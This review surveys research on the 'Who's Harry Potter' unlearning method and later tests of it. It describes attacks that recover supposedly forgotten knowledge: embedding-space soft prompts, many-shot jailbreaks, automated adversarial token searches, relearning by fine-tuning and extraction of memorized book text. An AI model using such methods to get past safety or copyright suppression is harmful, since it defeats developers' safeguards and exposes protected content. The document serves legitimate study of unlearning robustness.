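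The filtered text could not have taught the model Hermione's name, so the name must have survived the unlearning in some form. A toy experiment with lists of first names suggests why it came back. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists that put "Mark" after "Anthony", made it unlearn the lists, and then fine-tuned it on text that always stopped at "Anthony". After 17 steps, the model produced the pair in every test if the original lists had repeated it seven times, and never if they had contained it only once. Harry, Ron and Hermione appear together constantly, so their names should be easy to recover. The paper's abstract also describes recovering passages of Harry Potter word for word, but from models unlearned by other methods, including gradient ascent.

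### Trivia and the criticism of Familiarity

Lynch and colleagues' more basic objection was that a high Familiarity score requires a model to write names and terms from the books, which the WHP method trains it to avoid. A low score might therefore mean that the model has stopped using those words but kept much of the knowledge.

To get around this, they used GPT-4 to build a set of 1,239 trivia questions. In one version, the model wrote a short answer and GPT-4 marked it right or wrong. In the other, the model chose between two answers by writing only "A" or "B", so it never had to produce a word from the books. These two-choice questions had an easy form and a hard form, in which the wrong answer was more plausible. The WHP model trailed Llama-2 by far less on the two-choice questions than on Familiarity, and it scored higher than Llama-2 on the short answers.

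The vocabulary argument fits the two-choice questions well but the short answers less well, because an answer such as "Hedwig" is a name from the books. Lynch and colleagues also noted that answering a question is a different task from continuing a story, and two-thirds of the WHP training text was the novels. That may account for part of the result, but it does not explain why the WHP model would do better than the original. Unlearning can hardly have added knowledge of Harry Potter, so the difference probably comes from how the models phrased their answers or how GPT-4 marked them.

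Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) ran a smaller test in *Soft Prompt Threats*, with a very different result. They wrote 55 Harry Potter questions with simple answers and counted an answer as correct if it contained the right keyword. Llama-2 got about 19 right and the WHP model about 2.

| Test | Questions | Marked by | Llama-2 | WHP model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynch and colleagues, short answer | 1,239 | GPT-4 | Lower | Higher |
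| Lynch and colleagues, two choices | 1,239 | Exact match | Slightly higher | Slightly lower |
| Schwinn and colleagues, short answer | 55 | Keywords | 34.5% | 3.6% |

Both groups asked the same released model for short answers about the same books, so their results seriously conflict. A strict keyword match could miss some correct answers, and a lenient grader could accept some wrong ones, but neither seems likely to explain such a large gap. So the claim that the WHP model matches the original on trivia is less secure than it looks from the larger test alone.

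Lynch and colleagues also tested whether the answers could be read from the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to pick the right answer to the two-choice questions from that layer's activations. On easy questions, the probes were as accurate on the WHP model as on Llama-2, and more accurate than Llama-2's own answers. On hard questions, the probes were somewhat less accurate on the WHP model. A second kind of probe, trained without the right answers, gave less stable results.

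The probes suggest that much of the knowledge remained in the model. But the easy questions are those with implausible wrong answers, and a probe may learn to detect plausibility without using any knowledge of the books. The small gap on hard questions also suggests that the unlearning removed or blurred some detail.

### Attacks that use the model's weights

Anyone can download the WHP model, so an attacker is not limited to typing questions. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Schwinn and colleagues added embeddings that correspond to no real word and adjusted them until the model began its response as though about to answer. These target openings did not contain the answers. The best of these attacks raised the WHP model's share of correct answers on the 55 questions from 3.6 to 30.9 percent, close to Llama-2's 34.5 percent.

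Schwinn and colleagues did nearly as well by simply sampling 100 responses to each question, with settings that made unusual words more likely. This produced a correct answer to 27.8 percent of the questions, and combining both techniques raised the total to 38.2 percent. These totals count a question as answered if the right keyword appears in any of the responses, so some of the hits could be luck, whereas Llama-2's 34.5 percent comes from one attempt per question. The evidence from the embedding attack is stronger, because an attack tuned on a quarter of the questions still recovered 28.6 percent of the answers to the others.

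Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether a model could reproduce a particular text, a question closer to copyright. They searched for the shortest prompt, often gibberish, that makes a model output the text exactly. If the prompt has fewer tokens than the text, they count the text as memorized, because the missing information must come from the model. By this measure, nearly as much Harry Potter text was memorized after unlearning as before. They could elicit 57 percent of the Harry Potter responses from the original model and 50 percent from the WHP model. They cite the same chart for these figures and the memorization result, so both may come from a single measurement.

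Unlike the other tests, this one was checked for false positives. On a different family of models, Schwarzschild and colleagues found no short prompts that produced random strings or news articles published after training. The result is good evidence that exact wording survived in the WHP model. But their published example is Dumbledore's well-known line about choices, which the model could have learned from the many websites that quote it rather than from the novels. An ordinary user would also be very unlikely to type the prompt that retrieves it.

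Schwarzschild and colleagues also compared the probabilities the model gave to true and false answers. Unlearning made the true answers less likely, but they remained more likely than the false ones. Eldan and Russinovich had warned about this kind of hidden familiarity.

### Comparison with a plain instruction

Lynch and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative to the WHP method, which was to tell the model to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter. One of their two instructions said that the user was hiding the model's knowledge from copyright lawyers. The instructions lowered Llama-2's Familiarity score, but clearly less than the WHP method did, and they barely changed the WHP model's own score.

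Thaker and colleagues described prompting and filtering as comparable to fine-tuning in their abstract, but this apparent disagreement mostly disappears when the comparison uses the same model. Their instruction halved Llama-2-7B's Familiarity, but even 20 steps of the WHP method reduced it more, and they cited Lynch and colleagues as corroboration. The claim in the abstract rests on larger models. With the instruction, Llama-2-13B scored lower than the 7B model did after 20 steps of fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored lower than any of the Llama-2 models, including the fine-tuned ones. Thaker and colleagues acknowledged that these results are not directly comparable.

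The instruction also damaged Llama-2-7B's other abilities. Its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 0.577 to 0.189, below the 0.25 expected from random guessing. The WHP method had lowered it only to 0.557. An instruction also cannot protect a model that people can download, because they can leave it out. Thaker and colleagues, however, were considering honest users who reach the model through a company's servers. They argued that nobody had shown that fine-tuning resists extraction better than prompts and filters do, and the attacks on the WHP model's weights support that argument.

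### Side effects on related subjects

Eldan and Russinovich had tested the model's general abilities but not its knowledge of subjects close to Harry Potter. Lynch and colleagues wrote 45 to 50 prompts on each of five such subjects: English mythology, Dungeons & Dragons, *The Lord of the Rings*, *The Wizard of Oz* and the making of the Harry Potter films. The WHP model scored lower than Llama-2 on four of the five. Lynch and colleagues singled out the drops on English mythology and the making of the films as significant.

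The loss on the films is unsurprising, since Eldan and Russinovich had expected some forgetting of material about the series. The loss on English mythology is harder to excuse, because a model never trained on Harry Potter should still have that knowledge. But this test used an adapted version of Familiarity, a measure that Lynch and colleagues had criticized, and its instructions still gave wizards and fantasy as examples of typical themes. A model that avoids fantasy vocabulary could therefore score lower even if it retained the knowledge.

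### No public reply from the authors

Eldan and Russinovich do not appear to have published a reply to any of these tests, although Eldan corresponded with Lynch and colleagues. The model's description has stayed the same, and Microsoft's catalog entry, last updated in August 2025, mentions none of the outside results. As of early 2025, Microsoft had not changed the model on Hugging Face for more than a year, according to the file history.

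The closest thing to a later statement is a paper on a different method, Russinovich and Salem's *Obliviate* (2025), which aims to stop models from reproducing text word for word while leaving their knowledge of it intact. The method picks out tokens at regular intervals in a memorized passage and trains the model to predict something else at those points. On extracts from well-known books, including the first Harry Potter novel, it cut the longest word sequence shared by the output and the original to between two and five words. Russinovich and Salem wrote that the model should still understand what Harry Potter is and answer questions about it.

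This goal is much narrower than the one from 2023, though Russinovich and Salem did not present it as a response to criticism of the WHP model. By this standard, a model could correctly answer a question about muggles but would still fail if it reproduced the books word for word. Russinovich and Salem also limited their aim to normal use and conceded that a determined enough attacker might still extract the text.

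## Revisions of the method and later tests, mid-2024 to 2026

While other researchers attacked the released model, Liu and colleagues studied why the WHP method works and how to improve it. They applied it to a narrower task they call targeted unlearning. Given a document about a person, the model should forget the person but keep everything else in the document. After forgetting the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, for example, it should still know that the town of Rantzau is in Holstein. The WHP method suits this task because it replaces only the names the developer chooses.

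### Knowledge as a hidden common cause

Liu and colleagues treat the knowledge to be forgotten as a confounder between the prompt and its continuation, so unlearning means removing its influence. Statisticians use "confounder" for a hidden common cause that makes two things go together even if neither produces the other. For example, if a writer begins a sentence with "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of" and ends it with "Rantzau", the writer's knowledge of Wattenbach's life supplied both the year and the town.

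The standard correction holds the prompt fixed and averages over every value the confounder could have had:

p(Y | do(X = x)) = Σₑ p(Y | X = x, E = e) · p(E = e)

X is the prompt, Y is the next token, and E is the set of facts about Wattenbach. The "do" means somebody has set the prompt by hand, so its wording is no longer evidence about which facts are true. In effect, the formula describes how the sentence would continue if Wattenbach could have lived any life.

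A trained model supplies only the term of this sum for Wattenbach's actual life, and substituting other names supplies the rest. When the prompt begins "Paul Marston was born in", the model draws on whatever it associates with Paul Marston. Its prediction therefore estimates how the sentence about Wattenbach would continue if he had lived Marston's life. On this account, the WHP method is a special case that uses a single substitute life.

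The account led Liu and colleagues to make three changes:

- They average the predictions over 20 substitute names.
- They change the substitute's name back to the target's in the predictions, so that a passage about Wattenbach stays about Wattenbach. Eldan and Russinovich had only patched this problem. When Liu and colleagues skipped the step and used famous people as substitutes, a model asked for Dany Robin's birth name gave Donald Trump's.
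- They tell the model to complete a passage about the substitute. Without this instruction, Wattenbach's own dates, which are still in the text, can pull the prediction back toward his life.

They tested the result on Llama-2-7B-chat with 100 people who have Wikipedia pages and 476 questions that the model could answer before unlearning. The table shows how often the model responded that it lacked the information instead of inventing or leaking an answer. The other columns give a forgetting score out of 100 (higher is better) for two people forgotten at a time.

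| Method | Admits not knowing | Ordinary questions | Many-shot jailbreak | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHP method | 49% | 75.9 | 71.2 | 74.8 |
| Revised, one name | 82% | 87.1 | 90.5 | 73.0 |
| Revised, 20 names | 84% | 86.4 | 86.7 | 75.8 |
| Plain instruction to forget | 88% | 82.9 | 5.0 | 29.7 |

The revisions greatly reduced invented facts. Liu and colleagues attribute much of this to averaging, which spreads the probability over so many birthplaces that "I don't know" becomes a likely response. But the version with one name does almost as well in these figures, so the other two changes seem to matter more.

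The revised method's advantage was less consistent against jailbreaks. It was far ahead under a many-shot jailbreak, which puts up to 100 answered questions about other people before the real one. Under the embedding attack, which Schwinn and colleagues had used on the released model, it led the WHP method by only one point.

The experiment has two limitations as a test of the original method. Eldan and Russinovich's code was not available, so Liu and colleagues wrote their own version and left out the reinforced model. They also excluded anybody whose Wikipedia page had 2,000 or more views a month, because they considered facts about celebrities too entangled with other knowledge to remove without damaging the model. They did not test the method on Harry Potter, which by their reasoning is an exceptionally hard target.

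A second test used TOFU, a set of questions about made-up authors. Because a model learns about these authors only through fine-tuning, researchers can train a comparison model without them with little compute. The version with one name came closer to this retrained model than the version with 20. So a model that admits ignorance is not necessarily the one most like a model that never saw the data. This fits Eldan and Russinovich's explanation that Llama-2 makes things up about any unfamiliar name.

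### Attacking the model during training

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to make the forgetting harder to undo. Guo and another member of the team, Lynch, had tested the released model earlier that year. Latent adversarial training alternates between searching for small changes to the model's activations that make it more likely to produce the original Harry Potter text and training the model to write the generic text despite those changes. The developer doesn't have to guess which prompts an attacker will use, because the attack takes place inside the model.

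Sheshadri and colleagues applied this to Llama-2-7B-chat rather than to the model that Microsoft released. They trained it with a modified WHP method that also penalizes the model for predicting the real text. Eldan and Russinovich had rejected using such a penalty on its own, but Sheshadri and colleagues combined it with training on the generic text and added ordinary chat data to keep the training stable.

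Under jailbreak prompts, the original Llama-2 had a Familiarity score of 0.463. The WHP method lowered it to 0.059, and the modified method with adversarial training lowered it to 0.034. When a summary of the books preceded the question, the three scores were 0.575, 0.071 and 0.039. The WHP method therefore produced most of the reduction, and the extra training removed almost half of the remaining score. The modified method also reduced general ability more. The score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, was 46.7 percent for the original model, 46.3 percent after the WHP method and 43.9 percent after the modified method.

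All of these Harry Potter results rely on Familiarity, which Lynch and Guo had themselves criticized. The scores are also hard to compare between papers. Llama-2 scored higher in Spanish than in English here, the reverse of what Lynch and colleagues had found. Relearning would have been a harder test, but Sheshadri and colleagues ran it only on models that had unlearned biology and cybersecurity material. Repeated training on just two examples closed about 75 percent of the gap to the original model in models unlearned without adversarial training, and about 60 percent in models unlearned with it.

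### An automated search for leaks

In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) applied the WHP method to four models and then automated the search for leaks. They used 250 of Eldan and Russinovich's completion prompts, plus "Who is Harry Potter?", and added random tokens to the end of each. An algorithm then swapped these tokens one at a time to make the model more likely to begin its response with "Let's meet a famous wizard! Harry Potter is". During this search, GPT-4o mini checked the output for terms unique to the series that were not in the prompt. When it found one, the search stopped and a slower, more accurate model double-checked the result.

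| Share of prompts with a leak | Original model, no search | WHP method, no search | WHP method, after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.7% | 0% | 8.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.7% | 15.5% | 53.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.6% | 22.7% | 67.3% |

To and Le concluded that more of the supposedly forgotten knowledge remains hidden in larger models. The results for the two Llama models with the most leakage support the view that a good deal of knowledge survived. But the table has no figures for the original models after a search, so readers can't tell how much leakage the unlearning prevented. Llama-3.1-8B leaked more after unlearning with a search than before unlearning without one, but that difference reflects the search more than the unlearning.

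The search also steers the model toward Harry Potter, because its target phrase contains his name and a model that starts a response that way will probably go on to mention something from the series. The results for OPT-2.7B give a rough idea of the size of this effect. The original model leaked nothing on any prompt, but the unlearned version leaked on 5.2 percent of them after the search. Either OPT had knowledge that ordinary prompts didn't reach, or the procedure produces some leaks by itself. If the procedure does produce leaks, the 8.4 percent for Llama-2-7B is only a little above the background level.

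To and Le's other results favor the WHP method. On Llama-2-7B, average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 57.5 percent after unlearning, against 57.7 percent before. Gradient ascent lowered it to 38.7 percent and negative preference optimization to 35.2 percent. Both also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, to infinity. Outperforming a model that is useless is weak evidence for the WHP method, and gentler settings for the other two methods might have done less damage. But Eldan and Russinovich had predicted that methods that only penalize the right answer would damage the model in this way.

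To and Le also measured how far each model was from ICLM-7B, an unrelated model not trained on the series. The WHP method brought OPT much closer to ICLM-7B but moved Llama-2-7B further away, from 0.77 to 1.29 on their scale. This is weak evidence, because an unrelated model is a poor substitute for a retrained Llama-2, but it does not support the idea that the method approximates retraining.

### Quaffles on the Discworld

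*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) still used the WHP model as an example of failed forgetting three years after the model's release. Asked to name a magical sport played on broomsticks, with three hoops at each end and a small golden winged ball, the model answered "Quaffle" and placed the sport in Terry Pratchett's Discworld novels. Shostack had also seen it credit Pratchett with a word from Harry Potter. Asked in a second prompt who had helped three named characters create the Marauder's Map, the model didn't name the fourth, but its answer suggested a student of Beauxbatons Academy, a school from the books.

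Alkhatib and colleagues overstate the first response when they write that it correctly recovers the rules of Quidditch. The prompt already mentioned the hoops and the winged ball, and the rule the model added, that players hit the winged ball through the hoops, is wrong. The model did retrieve the word "Quaffle", the name of the ball that players throw through the hoops. Together with "Beauxbatons", this is good evidence that some vocabulary survived, though it is limited to two words.

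They argue more broadly that researchers should stop judging unlearning by how close a model is to a retrained one, because a small change in a model's parameters can greatly change its behavior, and a retrained model may still produce the unwanted content. They propose guarantees about outputs instead, such as a proven limit of 5 percent on how often a model produces infringing material, along with a minimum rate of acceptable answers on everything else.

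The Harry Potter example doesn't support the point about retraining, because the WHP model did train on the books. A better example is an image model trained only on openly licensed photographs, which still drew a recognizable SpongeBob for Alkhatib and colleagues. They acknowledge that their own proposal has a weakness too, because a guarantee of this kind usually assumes that future prompts resemble the ones in the test. The WHP model might pass a test of typical questions about Harry Potter and still fail when someone deliberately describes Quidditch without naming it.

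### From method to benchmark

Researchers now use Harry Potter to test unlearning more than they use the WHP method to perform it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) covering work up to August 2026, lists WHP first in its table of benchmarks, as a fixed body of text for testing copyright removal. But its table of representative methods omits WHP and includes negative preference optimization and RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activations when it reads text on the forbidden subject. Xu and colleagues don't rank all methods on one scale, and they warn that rankings can change depending on the measure used.

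In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show how the benchmark works in practice. They used RMU and two other recent methods to make two newer models unlearn Harry Potter, then tested the models with a four-choice quiz on which guessing scores 25 percent. They also compared training on excerpts from the novels with training on a synthetic textbook about the series, which GPT-4o mini wrote from little more than the name of the subject.

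The textbook generally worked better than excerpts from the novels. With RMU, the excerpts lowered Llama-3-8B's quiz score from 75.6 to 36.8 percent but also cut its score on grade-school math from 75.3 to 20.6 percent. The textbook lowered the quiz score to 26.2 percent, close to guessing, and left the math score at 73.3 percent. (In two of the six comparisons, the paper prints identical test scores for both kinds of text, apparently by mistake.) The textbook method would appeal to a developer in a copyright dispute because it doesn't use the novels at all, whereas the WHP method requires another round of training on them.

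A quiz score near chance suggests much more forgetting than any of the WHP model's results on Lynch and colleagues' two-choice questions, though the models and questions differ. It may still overstate the forgetting. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) applied probes like those of Lynch and colleagues to models after unlearning with several current methods. The probes could still identify whether a text came from the material the model was supposed to forget, including in a benchmark with Harry Potter content. A probe might do this partly by detecting the text's subject, which doesn't require the model to remember any particular fact.

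### Forgetting facts and removing text

Most of these tests measure what information a model can give about a fictional world. Copyright mainly protects an author's expression of a story, not the facts about it, although it can also cover distinctive characters. Correctly explaining what a Quaffle is does not necessarily involve copying, and a model that identifies Harry Potter as a British actor might still be able to recite a chapter. A low Familiarity score therefore does little to resolve a copyright case.

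A large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, including several people at Microsoft Research, wrote *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), which separates two goals that people tend to conflate when they talk about "unlearning". These are removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data on the model's parameters, and suppression, which stops the model from producing certain content. Retraining without that data achieves removal, but a model that has never seen a copyrighted picture of Spider-Man may still be able to draw him from what it learned elsewhere. Suppression deals with outputs more directly, but no filter or fine-tuning can anticipate every prompt or every use of the result.

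The WHP method fits neither category neatly, because it changes the model's parameters but targets only what the model writes. Bogen and colleagues doubt that any unlearning method will achieve full legal compliance. They think such methods may still have limited uses, and advise policymakers to consider what counts as a reasonable best effort when a company relies on one.

Researchers can measure whether a model contains a book's text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books from Books3. They took a 100-token passage at every tenth character of each book, prompted the model with the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the individual tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly.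 Even if the model gives every correct token a 90 percent chance, the whole sequence has a probability of about 0.5 percent. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent, or one success in a thousand tries.

Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger successor to the model Eldan and Russinovich used, had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost entirely. Given the first few words of the first chapter, it could generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also produced four whole books almost word for word, including the same Harry Potter novel and George Orwell's *1984*.

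These findings matter for unlearning because the model may legally count as a copy. Cooper and colleagues argue that a memorized book inside a model could matter to copyright law even if nobody can practically extract it, and that courts could order a company to destroy an infringing model, as they have with bootleg DVDs. They add that the copy might still be fair use and that their results don't clearly favor either side. If a court treated the model as an infringing copy, making the text harder to extract would not be enough.

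Cooper and colleagues studied only models that continue a text, not chat models, so their results don't cover the WHP model. The closest evidence on that model is Schwarzschild and colleagues' finding that short prompts could still draw out nearly as much exact Harry Potter text as before unlearning. There is also reason to doubt that the WHP method would work on a model that has memorized a whole book. For ordinary words, the method's training labels stay close to the baseline model's predictions, which in this case would be the next words of the book. Changing the names might stop the model from reciting the passage, but if it didn't, the training labels would reproduce the original wording. To and Le's largest model had 13 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Llama 3.1 70B, so their tests don't rule out this problem.
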